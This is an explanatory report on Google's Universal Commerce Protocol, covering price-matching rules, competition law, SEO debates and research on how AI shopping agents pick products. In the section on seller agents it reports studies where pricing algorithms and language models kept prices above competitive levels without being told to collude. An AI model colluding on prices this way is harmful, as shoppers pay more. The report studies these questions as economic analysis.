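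The ban is hard to enforce. Suppose a shop shows most visitors a price of $100 for a tent, but shows $115 to a customer who has already looked at it five times. Googlebot has no history with the shop, so the shop shows it $100, which matches the feed. A human reviewer would probably see $100 too. Google lists the ban among common causes of mismatched prices, which suggests that the ban is meant to keep feeds accurate, not to make shops treat customers equally.

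Google also makes an official exception for location. Merchants can submit different prices for different regions through Merchant Center, an option available worldwide by September 2025, according to PPC News Feed's *Google Merchant Updates Pricing Rules* (2025). The tent can therefore cost $100 in Ohio and $110 in Alaska if the shop submits both prices to Google.

Google also requires that anyone in the target country be able to buy the product at the submitted price without paying for a membership. A shop can submit a member price as its main price only if membership is free and open to everyone, signing up is simple, and the landing page clearly displays the price. If the main price depends on a coupon, everyone must be able to use the coupon.

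Suppose a coffee grinder costs $100, or $90 for members who pay $50 a year. The shop must submit $100 as the main price. In some countries, it can also show the $90 price through a feed attribute for loyalty programs.

These conditions make the advertised price available to everyone, but a shop can still charge some people less. Google's *Checkout requirements and best practices* forbids price increases during checkout but allows the price to drop in the cart if a promotion applies. Shops can therefore use automatic UCP discounts and Direct Offers for selected shoppers.

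The rule does protect people from a general markup for shopping through Google, but not from a higher list price everywhere.

Coupon codes create a less obvious price gap. According to Google's *Promo codes and discounts implementation*, a merchant receives codes from Google only if its UCP profile lists support for discounts. Without that support, a shopper with a $10 code could buy the grinder for $90 on the shop's site but would pay $100 through Google. The advertised price is $100 in both places, so Google's price checks would not detect the difference.

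### The price parity objection

*The Harm to Consumers and Sellers from Universal Commerce Protocol*, published on the competition policy website The Sling the week UCP launched, argued that Google's defense had made matters worse. It called the rule a form of price parity, which stops a seller from charging less in one sales channel than in another. The rule protects shoppers on Google from paying more than they would on the merchant's site, but it also stops a merchant from passing on the savings to shoppers who use a channel that costs the merchant less.

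Suppose a $100 sale costs the merchant $8 through Google and $2 on its own site. The merchant keeps $92 from the sale on Google. It could charge $94 on its own site and still keep $92, but the rule forbids it to advertise that price while its price on Google is $100. If half its sales come through each channel, it could charge $97 on both and keep an average of $92 per sale.

| | Own site | Google |
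| --- | --- | --- |
| Merchant's cost per sale | $2 | $8 |
| Separate prices that leave the merchant $92 | $94 | $100 |
| Single price that leaves $92 on average | $97 | $97 |
| Single price if selling through Google costs $12 | $99 | $99 |

If the merchant charges the same price on Google and on its own site, people who buy on the site pay $3 more than they otherwise would, which helps cover the cost of selling through Google.

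The last row of the table shows how the rule could also weaken competition between channels. If the merchant could set separate prices, an increase in the cost of selling through Google from $8 to $12 would raise the price on Google to $104. Shoppers could avoid the increase by buying on the merchant's site for $94. With a single price, everybody would pay $99, and nobody would save money by leaving Google. Google would therefore lose fewer sales if it raised its charges.

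The rule could hardly have had this effect before UCP. When someone clicked a shopping ad, the sale took place on the merchant's site, so the price on Google only advertised the price there. Requiring the two to match kept the ad accurate. With the new "Buy" button, Google and the merchant's site are separate places to buy, possibly with different costs, so the rule can now also limit price competition.

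### How well the objection fits Google's rule

The objection depends heavily on what Google charges, and the $8 in the example is invented. Google launched Universal Cart, a shopping cart that holds items from several stores, in the US on 15 October 2026. *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the announcement did not mention what merchants pay. Google's help page about UCP checkout and its introduction for developers don't mention a commission either, but there may still be one.

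If Google charges no commission, a sale on Google may cost the merchant about as much as a sale on its own site, because the merchant uses its own payment company for both. Advertising could still make the sale on Google more expensive, since the merchant may pay for the ad that leads to it, but merchants also buy ads to bring people to their own sites. The objection would be much stronger if Google introduced a substantial fee and kept the rule.

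The Sling also interprets the rule too broadly when it says merchants can't advertise lower prices on other platforms, including their own sites, than on Google. Google's post and the Merchant Center guides compare the price on Google only with the price on the merchant's own site. A merchant could therefore sell the $100 grinder for $96 on a marketplace with lower fees. Competition lawyers call this kind of rule "narrow" parity, and one that covers every channel "wide" parity. Wide parity does more damage because it stops a new platform from attracting shoppers with lower prices.

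Google's rule can still affect some rivals. If ChatGPT sends a shopper to the merchant's ordinary landing page, Google's guide forbids the merchant from showing that shopper a lower price for coming from ChatGPT. The merchant would have to offer the saving another way, such as with a coupon.

Coupons and cart promotions weaken the objection further. In the $94 example, the merchant could list the product at $100 on its site and take $6 off in the cart. Google explicitly allows something similar when a manufacturer sets a minimum advertised price. If that minimum is $100 and the merchant sells the product for $85, the merchant submits $100 to Google and can write "Add to cart for final price" on its landing page.

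This only partly solves the problem, because the merchant can't advertise the lower price on its own landing page. A shopper has to visit the site and start a purchase to discover that price, and someone comparing listings on Google may never do so.

Warren asked Google in February whether its contracts require retailers to charge the same prices on their own sites as on Google. The published guides, which cover much of this question, require advertised prices to match but allow final prices to differ if a promotion applies.

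### The ad-tech ruling and the Amazon cases

The Sling compares the rule with Google's Unified Pricing Rules for online advertising, which a federal court found anticompetitive. Website publishers sell advertising space through automated auctions on several exchanges and set a price floor, the lowest bid they will accept. A publisher could once set a floor of $3 on Google's exchange and $2 on a rival's. The Unified Pricing Rules barred publishers who used Google's ad software from setting a higher floor for Google's exchange than for others.

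Publishers had used higher price floors on Google's exchange to spread their income across several exchanges and reduce Google's dominance. They disliked the new rules but felt unable to leave because Google had tied its ad software to its exchange. Judge Leonie Brinkema concluded that Google had used its monopoly power to take away a choice that promoted competition. She issued her opinion on 17 April 2025, but The Sling dates it to 5 August 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search.

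The merchant rule resembles Unified Pricing Rules because both stop a seller from asking a higher price on Google than elsewhere. But Unified Pricing Rules directly protected Google's exchange against rival exchanges, while the merchant rule only bars prices above those on the seller's own site. Merchants can also decline UCP checkout and keep their ordinary Google listings. Google would still check prices in those listings, but all the sales would take place on the merchant's site, leaving no second channel to compare.

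Brinkema's ruling also relied on Google's monopoly power over publishers. The Sling accepts that Google could deny having such power in shopping, where it competes with Amazon, but argues that Google could use its power in search to gain an advantage in shopping, since AI Mode is part of Search. The argument is plausible, especially for shops that depend on Google for customers, but a court would need evidence that merchants can't realistically refuse Google's terms.

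France's competition authority warned in July 2026 about companies becoming locked in to AI agents, according to Rijo. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for 84% of those agents. The combined figure doesn't show how much power Google has by itself.

Amazon is a closer comparison in one respect, because it also runs a marketplace where other companies sell to shoppers. It had an explicit price parity policy for its sellers but dropped it in Europe in 2013, during investigations by competition authorities, and in the United States in 2019, under pressure from Senator Richard Blumenthal.

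The FTC alleges that Amazon continued to enforce price parity indirectly, through an internal system that disqualified sellers from the Buy Box if they offered lower prices elsewhere. The Buy Box is the prominent purchase button on Amazon's product pages, and it usually goes to one seller. Amazon still faced antitrust suits over this practice in January 2026. These claims were allegations, unlike the ruling on Unified Pricing Rules.

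The alleged Amazon practice is broader than Google's rule because it covers lower prices on other companies' sites. Amazon also charges sellers fees, which gives them a reason to set lower prices elsewhere. But Google's penalties can be harsher. A seller who loses the Buy Box can still sell on Amazon, while a merchant suspended from Merchant Center loses its shopping ads and listings.

### Could sellers' AI agents collude?

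Warren also wrote in her February letter that UCP could lead to tacit collusion by helping retailers' AI agents communicate, since those agents have an implicit goal of maximizing profits. Tacit collusion means that competitors keep prices high without agreeing to do so. For example, two shops might sell the same toaster for $50. Either could win customers by charging $45, but each expects the other to match the cut within an hour, so neither makes it. Because there is no agreement, this is generally legal in the United States and therefore hard to stop.

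Warren describes the communication inaccurately. She quotes a post in which Pichai said UCP lets agents "talk to each other across every step of the shopping journey", but she added the phrase "at different retailers" herself. UCP messages pass between a platform and a merchant, and the functions Rijo lists, such as catalog search, checkout and order updates, don't connect one merchant with another. A merchant's public profile doesn't include its prices either.

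A retailer could still use UCP to monitor a competitor's prices by running its own shopping agent and querying the competitor's catalog, as a platform would. Retailers already collect prices from each other's websites, but UCP's standard format could make this cheaper and faster. Speed matters because a shop gains little from a price cut if its rivals match it almost immediately.

Experiments have shown that pricing software can keep prices high without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues had simple learning algorithms compete as sellers in a simulated market. The algorithms could see past prices but could not message each other. After hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price,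 the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices in a similar market. The models charged more than competitive sellers would, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the instructions changed the prices a lot, and the models' written plans included avoiding price wars.

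There is also some evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2024) studied German gas stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted them.

These studies support Warren's general concern but provide little evidence against UCP. The high prices came from price-setting software, which UCP does not supply, and retailers can use either one without the other. The experiments also involved few sellers, and many products on Google have more.

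Personalized discounts could make tacit collusion harder. If one shop secretly offers some customers a $50 toaster for $40, its competitor may not notice and can't easily match the price. The same secrecy makes it hard for shoppers to compare these discounts.

Google's price rule has the opposite effect. A shop that advertises the toaster for $45 on its own site must also show $45 on Google, where competitors are more likely to see it. The shop therefore has less time to win customers before competitors respond, and it gives up $5 on each Google sale.

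## The claim that the protocol would end SEO and Google's reply

In the week of the launch, some search marketers predicted that UCP would leave them with little work to do.

### The exchange on Bluesky

Ramon Eijkemans, who works in SEO, told his colleagues on Bluesky, in cruder words, that they were in serious trouble. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's John Mueller Says Universal Commerce Protocol Won't Kill SEO* (2026) printed the exchange on 15 January. "UCP takes over all optimizations," Eijkemans wrote. "Our clients can only fulfill and pay ads." On this view, shops would ship orders and buy advertising, and SEO workers would have no unpaid visibility left to work on. He also expected non-commercial content to leave search and move behind paywalls, and SEO workers to move into engineering product feeds or into public relations.

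John Mueller, a search advocate at Google, replied "I disagree", but added that it is always good to be nimble with technology. He told SEOs to help clients set up UCP rather than ignore it, so that customers who want to buy through AI can do so. But he wrote that it "won't be the only way customers buy in the future".

The trade press summed up Mueller's reply as "won't kill SEO", a phrase from Search Engine Roundtable's headline, but the reply doesn't mention SEO. In its daily roundup, Search Engine Roundtable (2026) shortened the story to "Google said Universal Commerce Protocol won't kill SEO", which made one employee's answer on social media sound like a company position.

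Mueller disagreed with the post as a whole but gave a reason against only one part of it:

| Eijkemans's prediction | Mueller's answer |
| --- | --- |
| UCP takes over all optimization | Buying through AI will be one way to buy among several |
| Shops can only fulfill orders and pay for ads | Nothing about ads or unpaid visits |
| Non-commercial content leaves search for paywalls | Nothing |
| SEO workers move to product feeds or PR | SEOs should help clients set up UCP |

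Barry Schwartz, who founded Search Engine Roundtable, sided with Mueller, citing Pichai's view that people will keep using physical shops and websites as well as AI agents. That is probably right, but it leaves open how large each channel will be. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 orders a month on its website from unpaid search, and 700 of them move to checkout inside an AI assistant. Customers still buy through the website, but work that brings people to it is worth much less.

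A better objection to Eijkemans's first prediction, which Mueller did not make, is that UCP handles the purchase, while Google's own systems choose which products to show. A shopper can find a tent in AI Mode and buy it on the shop's website without using UCP, or find it in ordinary search results and press the UCP "Buy" button. If SEO workers lose influence over which tents people see, it will be because of how Google's AI selects products, and it would happen even if UCP failed.

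Mueller came close to agreeing with Eijkemans about careers. Setting up Google's checkout includes work on a shop's product feed, so an SEO worker who followed Mueller's advice would be doing some of the feed engineering that Eijkemans predicted.

### Ads, visits and non-commercial sites

Advertising in AI Mode has grown since Eijkemans's post. *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google extended these ads to more countries on 28 October. Google also updated its help document to state that exact and phrase match keywords are eligible when a search shows direct commercial intent. Advertisers use these settings to limit an ad to searches that closely match their chosen words, so a shop that bids on "waterproof tent" can try to reach someone who asks AI Mode for one.

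Shops can still appear without paying. Google tells them that a product feed can help their products show up in AI answers, and the same feeds supply its free listings. Eijkemans was therefore wrong, at least up to December 2026, that clients could only pay for ads. He may still have been right about the direction of change, and Mueller did not say in his reply how much room unpaid listings would keep.

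A shop may also get less from each ad if the sale takes place on Google. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s UCP Checkout Brings New Tradeoffs For Retailers* gives the example of a retailer that spends $30 on Google ads to win a customer who buys a $50 product. If the product costs the retailer $30, the retailer loses $10 on that first sale. It can make the money back if the customer adds a case or a memory card, or returns to buy something else. A retailer that can't suggest accessories or reach the customer again may not recover the loss.

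Google had partly addressed the worry about visits before UCP existed. In December 2025, Mueller and his colleague Danny Sullivan argued that the quality of clicks matters as well as their number, since people who arrive from AI answers are more engaged and spend longer on the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Danny Sullivan & John Mueller On SEO For AI* summarizes their case, including the suggestion that clicks from traditional search may have been less valuable. Their argument is reasonable for a shop that loses casual browsers and keeps its buyers, but it is less helpful when buyers stay on Google to use UCP checkout.

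The prediction about paywalls has little to do with UCP. A newspaper or recipe site with nothing to sell has no use for a checkout protocol, but it loses readers if Google's AI answers their questions on the results page. Such a site now has an alternative to a paywall, because a setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners, lets it keep its content out of AI Mode and AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that the setting reached all websites on 31 August.

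Sites that opt out get no traffic from Google's AI features, but Search Engine Land reports that Google does not use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of search. A recipe site could therefore stay in the ordinary results without contributing to AI answers, though it would lose more visitors as more people use AI Mode.

### What other search marketers expected

Other marketers agreed that their work would change but were less sure that it would disappear. In *What UCP Means for Ecommerce SEO*, published on 13 January 2026, the international SEO consultant Aleyda Solis argued that the field would expand to cover product data and the purchase itself.

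Solis mainly argued that a high ranking is useless to an AI agent that can't complete the order. Merchants must enter their return policy and customer support details in Merchant Center, and the product identifiers in the feed must match those used at checkout. If a shop's feed lists a jacket as JKT-01 but its checkout software lists it as JKT-1, the purchase would fail even if the jacket's page ranked first in the search results. Solis thought SEO teams should find such problems, which would mean working more closely with engineers and lawyers.

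On Google, a product that isn't set up for UCP checkout lacks the "Buy" button but can still have an ordinary listing, so Solis overstated the risk when she wrote that incomplete capabilities mean "invisibility, even for strong brands". She was more cautious about traffic, leaving open whether a higher rate of completed sales would make up for the lost visits. She also thought shops' usual analytics might miss purchases made on Google.

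Solis and Eijkemans both expected product feeds to matter more, but Solis saw work on feeds as an addition to SEO, while Eijkemans saw it as what would remain after SEO. Their disagreement is partly about what to call this work and partly about whether shops can still gain unpaid visibility by improving their pages as well as correcting their data.

Jordan Koene, head of the SEO company Previsible, thought the protocol itself might not matter much. In *Google's Universal Commerce Protocol* (Koene, 2026), published the day after the launch, he pointed out that Google had released it on a Sunday, days after Microsoft announced Copilot Checkout. He allowed that UCP might be partly a publicity move and later merge into something else. He cared more that chatbots were becoming places where people find, compare and buy products without leaving. He called the result "visibility without a click and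 conversion without a website".

His explanation was that when a shopper leaves a chatbot to buy something, the company behind it may not know whether its recommendation led to a sale. A checkout inside the chat records the sale, making it easier for the company to prove its value to merchants and earn money from it.

Events since January have only partly supported Koene. He had argued that every AI company wants to keep the purchase on its own platform, but OpenAI retreated from its own checkout and let merchants use theirs. Google has gone further in the direction he described. In November, Osmundson (2026) reported in *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* that Google's checkout was expanding to Canadian shoppers. However, according to Google, shoppers who use its Universal Cart can still transfer their items to the merchant's site and pay there.

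Members of WebmasterWorld, a forum for website owners, discussed who would stand between shops and their customers. A member named Whitey started a thread on 12 January and called UCP the biggest shift since the introduction of mobile. *Early Observations on UCP and the Direction of SEO* (Whitey, 2026) centers on whether merchants will sell more directly or be "re-intermediated at a deeper, less visible layer". The worry is that a shop could remain the legal seller and charge the customer's card, yet depend on Google for every order.

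Another member asked for a plain-English explanation, which Whitey gave in May, after Google had extended UCP to travel. A traveler used to search, click through to websites, compare them and book. With UCP, the traveler asks an AI, which compares live prices, recommends an option and makes the booking. Whitey did not expect websites to disappear but thought Google might become the dominant layer above merchants and affiliates. Affiliates, which are sites that earn a commission when their readers buy from a shop, have more to lose than merchants. A hotel still gets the booking if the traveler never leaves Google, but a hotel review site may get nothing.

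Search Engine Journal compared retailers under UCP to Amazon sellers, who reach a huge audience but give up much of their control over how customers shop. Unlike Amazon, UCP leaves the products in the retailer's own systems. Merchants depend on Google more because of the size of its audience than because of the protocol. A shop can decline Google's checkout, but it may lose too many sales if its competitors accept and shoppers come to expect a "Buy" button.

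The site also reported that some analysts called the change an "extinction event" for certain kinds of retailer, but noted that this rested on untested assumptions about how many shops and shoppers would adopt the checkout. A retailer that competes on price and fast delivery might lose little when a customer skips its website, but a specialist outdoor shop relies on people reading its guides and browsing related gear.

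### Google's later advice on SEO and AI Mode

Google has said since January that SEO for its AI features is largely the same as SEO for ordinary search. Some marketers sell the work separately under the name generative engine optimization, or GEO. When a Reddit user asked whether SEO was still enough, Google's John Mueller answered that the name doesn't matter but that AI "is not going away". Goodwin reports in *Google’s John Mueller on SEO vs. GEO* that Mueller advised businesses to find out what share of their audience uses AI before deciding how much time to spend on it.

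Google (2026) announced its first full guide to the subject on 15 May. According to the guide, SEO still matters because AI Mode and AI Overviews use Google's ordinary ranking systems to retrieve pages from its search index, then draw on those pages to write an answer. The model also generates several related searches from one question, a technique Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

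A garden shop's page about herbicides could therefore contribute to the answer even if it ranks poorly for the original question. This is good evidence against the claim that optimization has ended, since Google must index a page before it can appear in these answers. But the shop may get fewer visits than before if shoppers read the answer and don't visit its site.

In the guide, Google also lists popular techniques that website owners can ignore, including creating special text files for AI, breaking pages into small pieces, and rewriting them for machines. Mass-producing pages for every variation of a search can violate Google's spam policy. Search marketer Lily Ray wrote on X that, according to the guide, SEO is still the foundation, and Pedro Dias joked that the "GEO bros" would not be happy, Search Engine Roundtable reported.

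Google's advice for shops is closer to what Solis predicted. It recommends Merchant Center feeds to make products visible in AI answers, and its help page on UCP checkout calls Merchant Center the "central hub" for product data. But the guide mentions UCP only once, as an emerging technology, in a section for businesses that find AI agents relevant and have "extra time". Within a week, Google's commerce team was promoting new UCP features to retailers as a major step.

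In June, Mueller answered a question about AI agents that browse websites for people. He expected most principles to stay the same, because a site that is useful to people will generally also work for agents. Search Engine Journal's *Google Answers Question About SEO For AI Agents* (2026) also quotes his warning against "blindly blocking" them. This advice is sensible for agents that visit a shop's pages, but a UCP purchase can bypass them, so the shop also has to maintain its connection to Google.

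Google also announced reports that show website owners how often their sites appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). The reports reached websites worldwide at the end of August. A shop can use them to check whether it has become less visible, but appearing in these features doesn't mean that anyone visited the shop's site or bought anything.

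Mueller repeated in August that there was "nothing really special" to do for AI answers in Google Search. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *There Is Nothing Special To Do For Generative AI Responses In Search* (2026), he admitted that he hadn't fully understood the question, though his answer matches the guide. The article adds that Microsoft's Bing disagrees with Google about whether SEO for AI is the same as ordinary SEO. Google's advice may therefore not apply to other companies' assistants, including any that use UCP.

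In an October interview, Mueller warned against tricks such as publishing thousands of "best of" lists to get into AI answers. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Mueller compared mass-produced AI content to hiding white text on a white background, an old trick that worked until search engines could detect it.

Google's most recent statement concerns structured data, the labels in a page's code that identify details such as a product's price. Solis called these labels fundamental to UCP in January, but Google said in its guide in May that AI search does not require them. A slide at a Google event helps reconcile the two positions. *Google Shows How Structured Data Reaches AI Mode Answers* (Southern, 2026), published on 4 December, reports that AI Mode does not read the raw labels when someone asks a question. Google first processes them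 into its index of entities, such as products and companies. The labels can therefore still influence an answer, but AI Mode cannot use a shop's correction to a label until Google has processed it.

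## How products are chosen for display in AI Mode

When a shopper asks AI Mode for a product, Google draws on several sources to determine which few products to show, including the labels in a page's code, merchants' feeds, customer reviews, other websites and ads. Google has described these sources publicly, but marketers have inferred much of what they believe about how much each one counts.

### From a question to a few products

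When a shopper asks AI Mode for a product, Google draws on the Shopping Graph, its store of product data, which dates from 2021. According to Pichai, the listings include stock, prices and reviews. He said in January that Google refreshes 2 billion of its 50 billion listings an hour. At that rate, refreshing every listing once would take about 25 hours if Google treated them all alike. It probably refreshes some many times a day and others less often.

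| Step | What Google has documented | What outsiders infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect product data | Merchants' feeds supply products, prices and stock | How soon one shop's changes take effect |
| Search the web | Ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages for several related searches | Which kinds of website affect the choice of product |
| Read structured data | Google processes the labels into an index before AI Mode uses them | How much the labels help a product appear |
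| Select products | AI Mode shows the "most relevant" ones | How Google balances price, ratings and fit |
| List the sellers | AI Mode and ordinary search use the same Shopping Graph | That a low price counts for less in AI Mode |
| Add ads | Ads can appear in AI Mode, and Direct Offers carry a "Sponsored deal" label | How closely ads follow the AI's answer |

In its January announcement, Google described product selection only as elevating the most relevant products. In a search for a kettle, that could mean the closest match to the request or a looser match with much better reviews. The difference matters because AI Mode showed only about four products per search in Productrise's comparison, so a kettle that would have come tenth in the ordinary search carousel might not appear at all.

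Other websites may matter as much as a retailer's own site in determining which products are displayed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recorded which sources Google displayed with its answers to product questions. Of the AI Overviews that displayed sources, 35% included Reddit and 30% included YouTube. Retailers and marketplaces made up only 17.8% of the websites shown, and manufacturers 16.1%. The Gemini app showed more professional reviews, with editorial and review sites making up 45.2% of its sources. The study did not cover AI Mode, and a displayed source did not necessarily influence the recommendation. Still, a product that reviewers ignore could be at a disadvantage even if its product page is good.

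The answers also change from one attempt to the next. When the researchers repeated a question, two Gemini answers had on average only 29% of their combined products in common, and two AI Overviews had 42%. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A merchant therefore learns very little from a single AI Mode search that omits its product.

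In May, Google announced a Merchant Center tool that compares a brand's "share of voice" on Google's AI services with that of similar brands. The tool is available to merchants in some countries.

### What a merchant must supply

A merchant needs a valid product feed for its products to appear in Google's shopping ads and free listings. Google's *Overview of Merchant Center's product data specification* states that a product may not appear if a required attribute is missing, and may appear less often if a recommended one is missing. Google rarely connects the contents of a feed this directly with how often people see a product.

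Errors in product data can be as harmful as missing data. According to Google's *Product data specification*, wrong product identifiers, poor images and conflicts between the feed and the website can prevent listings from showing.

Retailers can also provide new conversational attributes. Google announced "dozens" of attributes in January, initially for a small group of retailers, and opened conversational attributes to retailers worldwide in May. Productsup's *Google introduces 6 conversational attributes in Merchant Center* counts six in Google's documentation, including answers to common questions, links to product documents, and related products. All six are optional, and omitting them does not affect whether Google approves a product.

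Google's rules for the question-and-answer attribute are the most detailed. Google's *Question and answer [question_and_answer]* allows up to 30 pairs per product and 10,000 characters in total. Merchants may not include prices, dates or lists of search terms, and should not repeat what is already in the title or description. If a merchant links to a document that contains the same information, Google extracts the questions and answers from it.

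Google accepts these answers from sellers, users and manufacturers. When a shopper reads in AI Mode that a kettle is safe to leave on, the information may come from the company selling it. Google tells merchants to be accurate, but the shopper might trust the statement less if they knew the seller wrote it.

A product that people can find on Google has a "Buy" button only if the merchant also sets native_commerce to TRUE. SALT.agency's *The Non-Technical Marketer & SEO Overview to Google's Universal Commerce Protocol* explains two other attributes that some products need. The consumer_notice attribute carries legal warnings, such as those about choking hazards, and merchant_item_id connects the product's identifier in the feed with the one in the shop's checkout software.

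According to the agency, personalized items, subscriptions, digital goods and age-restricted products such as alcohol cannot use the checkout. A personalized item such as an engraved mug can still have an ordinary listing that sends the shopper to the merchant's site.

Google also has to accept the merchant. In April the checkout was for selected merchants in the US, and by July Google had added Canada and Australia to its help page. The steps in Google's *How to onboard to the Universal Commerce Protocol in Merchant Center* are:

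1. The merchant builds the technical connection.
2. It fills in a form to express interest.
3. Google selects the merchants that can take part.
4. The merchant tests its UCP profile, account linking and checkout in a trial environment.

In this order, a merchant pays for the engineering before knowing whether Google will accept it. Google's general help page puts the form before the technical work, which would be safer for a shop with a small budget. Merchants that rely on another company's shop software have to ask that company about its plans.

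### An ordinary listing and an enriched one

Google's instructions use a kettle as an example. The table shows how a shop might list it with and without the optional information. The price and the descaling powder are invented.

| | Ordinary listing | Enriched listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Electric tea kettle | Electric tea kettle |
| Price and stock | $45, in stock | $45, in stock |
| Temperatures | Not given | 175°F for green or white tea, with higher settings up to boiling |
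| Safety | Not given | Shuts off to help prevent operation when empty |
| Keep-warm function | Not given | Up to 15 minutes |
| Related product | None | Descaling powder |
| native_commerce | Blank | TRUE |
| Where the shopper pays | On the shop's website | On Google, if Google has accepted the merchant |

The shopper wanted a kettle that suits green tea and switches itself off. The enriched listing covers both points. With the ordinary listing, Google has to find the answers elsewhere, perhaps on the shop's own page or in a review. If the shop's page already explains the temperatures clearly, the extra attributes may add little. They should help most when the details are in a manual or known only to the shop's staff.

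The native_commerce setting, which turns on checkout on Google, is separate from the product details in a listing. A merchant could add a kettle's temperatures and safety information without offering checkout, or turn on checkout for a kettle with a sparse listing.

Google's example also contains a mistake, since it describes the kettle as having five temperature settings but lists only four. If a merchant made the same error, AI Mode could repeat it to shoppers.

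### Does adopting UCP improve ranking?

Google tells merchants that adopting its checkout does not affect their ranking. The benefits listed on its introductory page for developers include easier purchases and continued control of customer data, but not a higher ranking.

Products can appear in AI Mode without UCP. The same page's statement that UCP "unlocks access to users" in AI Mode therefore refers to a new way of selling there, though a merchant could mistake it for a promise of visibility. Clear Ads, a marketing agency, similarly describes native_commerce as controlling access to the checkout, not as a ranking signal. This is the agency's interpretation and doesn't independently confirm what Google says.

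Nobody appears to have published an independent test of whether native_commerce affects which products AI Mode shows. A merchant with 200 similar products could run one by turning on native_commerce for a random 100 of them and asking AI Mode the same shopping questions many times over several weeks. If the 100 products with the button appeared more often, that would suggest that Google favors them. The test would miss any advantage that Google gave to every product from a participating merchant, so researchers would also need to compare shops that joined with similar shops that did not.

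Comparing a merchant's visibility before and after it adopts UCP would be misleading. A merchant preparing for UCP has to check its identifiers and may also add the conversational attributes. These improvements to its feed could make its products more visible even if Google ignored the checkout. A merchant that only wants more visibility can improve its feed without adding the checkout.

Senator Warren asked Google how it would treat products from retailers that do not use UCP, citing its history of favoring its own services. In 2024, an EU court upheld a €2.4 billion fine against Google for promoting its own price-comparison service in search results and demoting rival services.

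The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids Google to rank its own products and services above similar ones from other companies. It also requires Google's ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. A product sold by a UCP merchant is not Google's own, so the ban does not obviously apply. But a rival could argue that boosting products with a "Buy" button favors Google's checkout service. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which allows the authority to impose rules on how Google ranks results. Neither set of rules protects merchants in the United States, where Google first introduced the checkout.

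### Experiments on how AI agents choose

Several research teams have given AI models a choice of products and changed one detail at a time. These experiments test models outside AI Mode, without Google's systems for retrieving and ranking products, but they show what can affect which product a model picks from a list.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked three AI models to buy one of eight products on a page. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, including toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

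The table starts with a product that a model would choose 10% of the time and shows how one change would affect that share. The figures for price and reviews are calculated from the study's published estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
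| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

With all three models, adding a tenth of a star to a product's rating raised its chance of being chosen more than a 10% discount did. The shopping site's "Overall Pick" label had an even larger effect on Gemini, making it about four times as likely to choose the product. If a platform's AI favors the platform's own endorsements this strongly, whoever awards the label has a great deal of power over sales.

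The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen, but an ad can still help if it buys a better position, because position mattered a lot. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product chosen 4.5% of the time at the bottom right would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 chose products in the first column more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose those in the third and fourth.

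The models also showed position preferences when the researchers gave them a plain list of product data, as a UCP-style connection might, and not just a web page. Claude and GPT-4.1 favored the first item, and Gemini favored the third. Telling the models to ignore position did little to change this. The preferences could also change suddenly, as when an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its favored row from the bottom to the top. A merchant that tailors its listings to one model's preferences may have to redo them after the next update.

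In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found a different order effect in a simulated market where customers' agents contacted restaurants or building contractors, whose own agents replied with offers. Customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better one. They also chose worse with more options. As search results increased from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

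The finding about long lists is more relevant to AI Mode than the race to reply first, which has no close equivalent there because Google already holds the product data. When the researchers gave the agents only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. An agent's choice therefore depends heavily on the search system that produces its shortlist, and in AI Mode that system belongs to Google.

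### What sellers can gain by changing their wording

Merchants control their product descriptions, and some already ask chatbots to rewrite them. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, while one for an iPhone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. The researchers changed only one seller's description at a time. If every seller rewrote its description, many of the gains would probably cancel out.

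*E-GEO* (2025) tested simple AI rewrites on 2,000 shopping queries and found almost no connection between a longer description and a better rank, so merchants who pad their descriptions are probably wasting their time. Bulleted lists also explained little of the improvement in rank.

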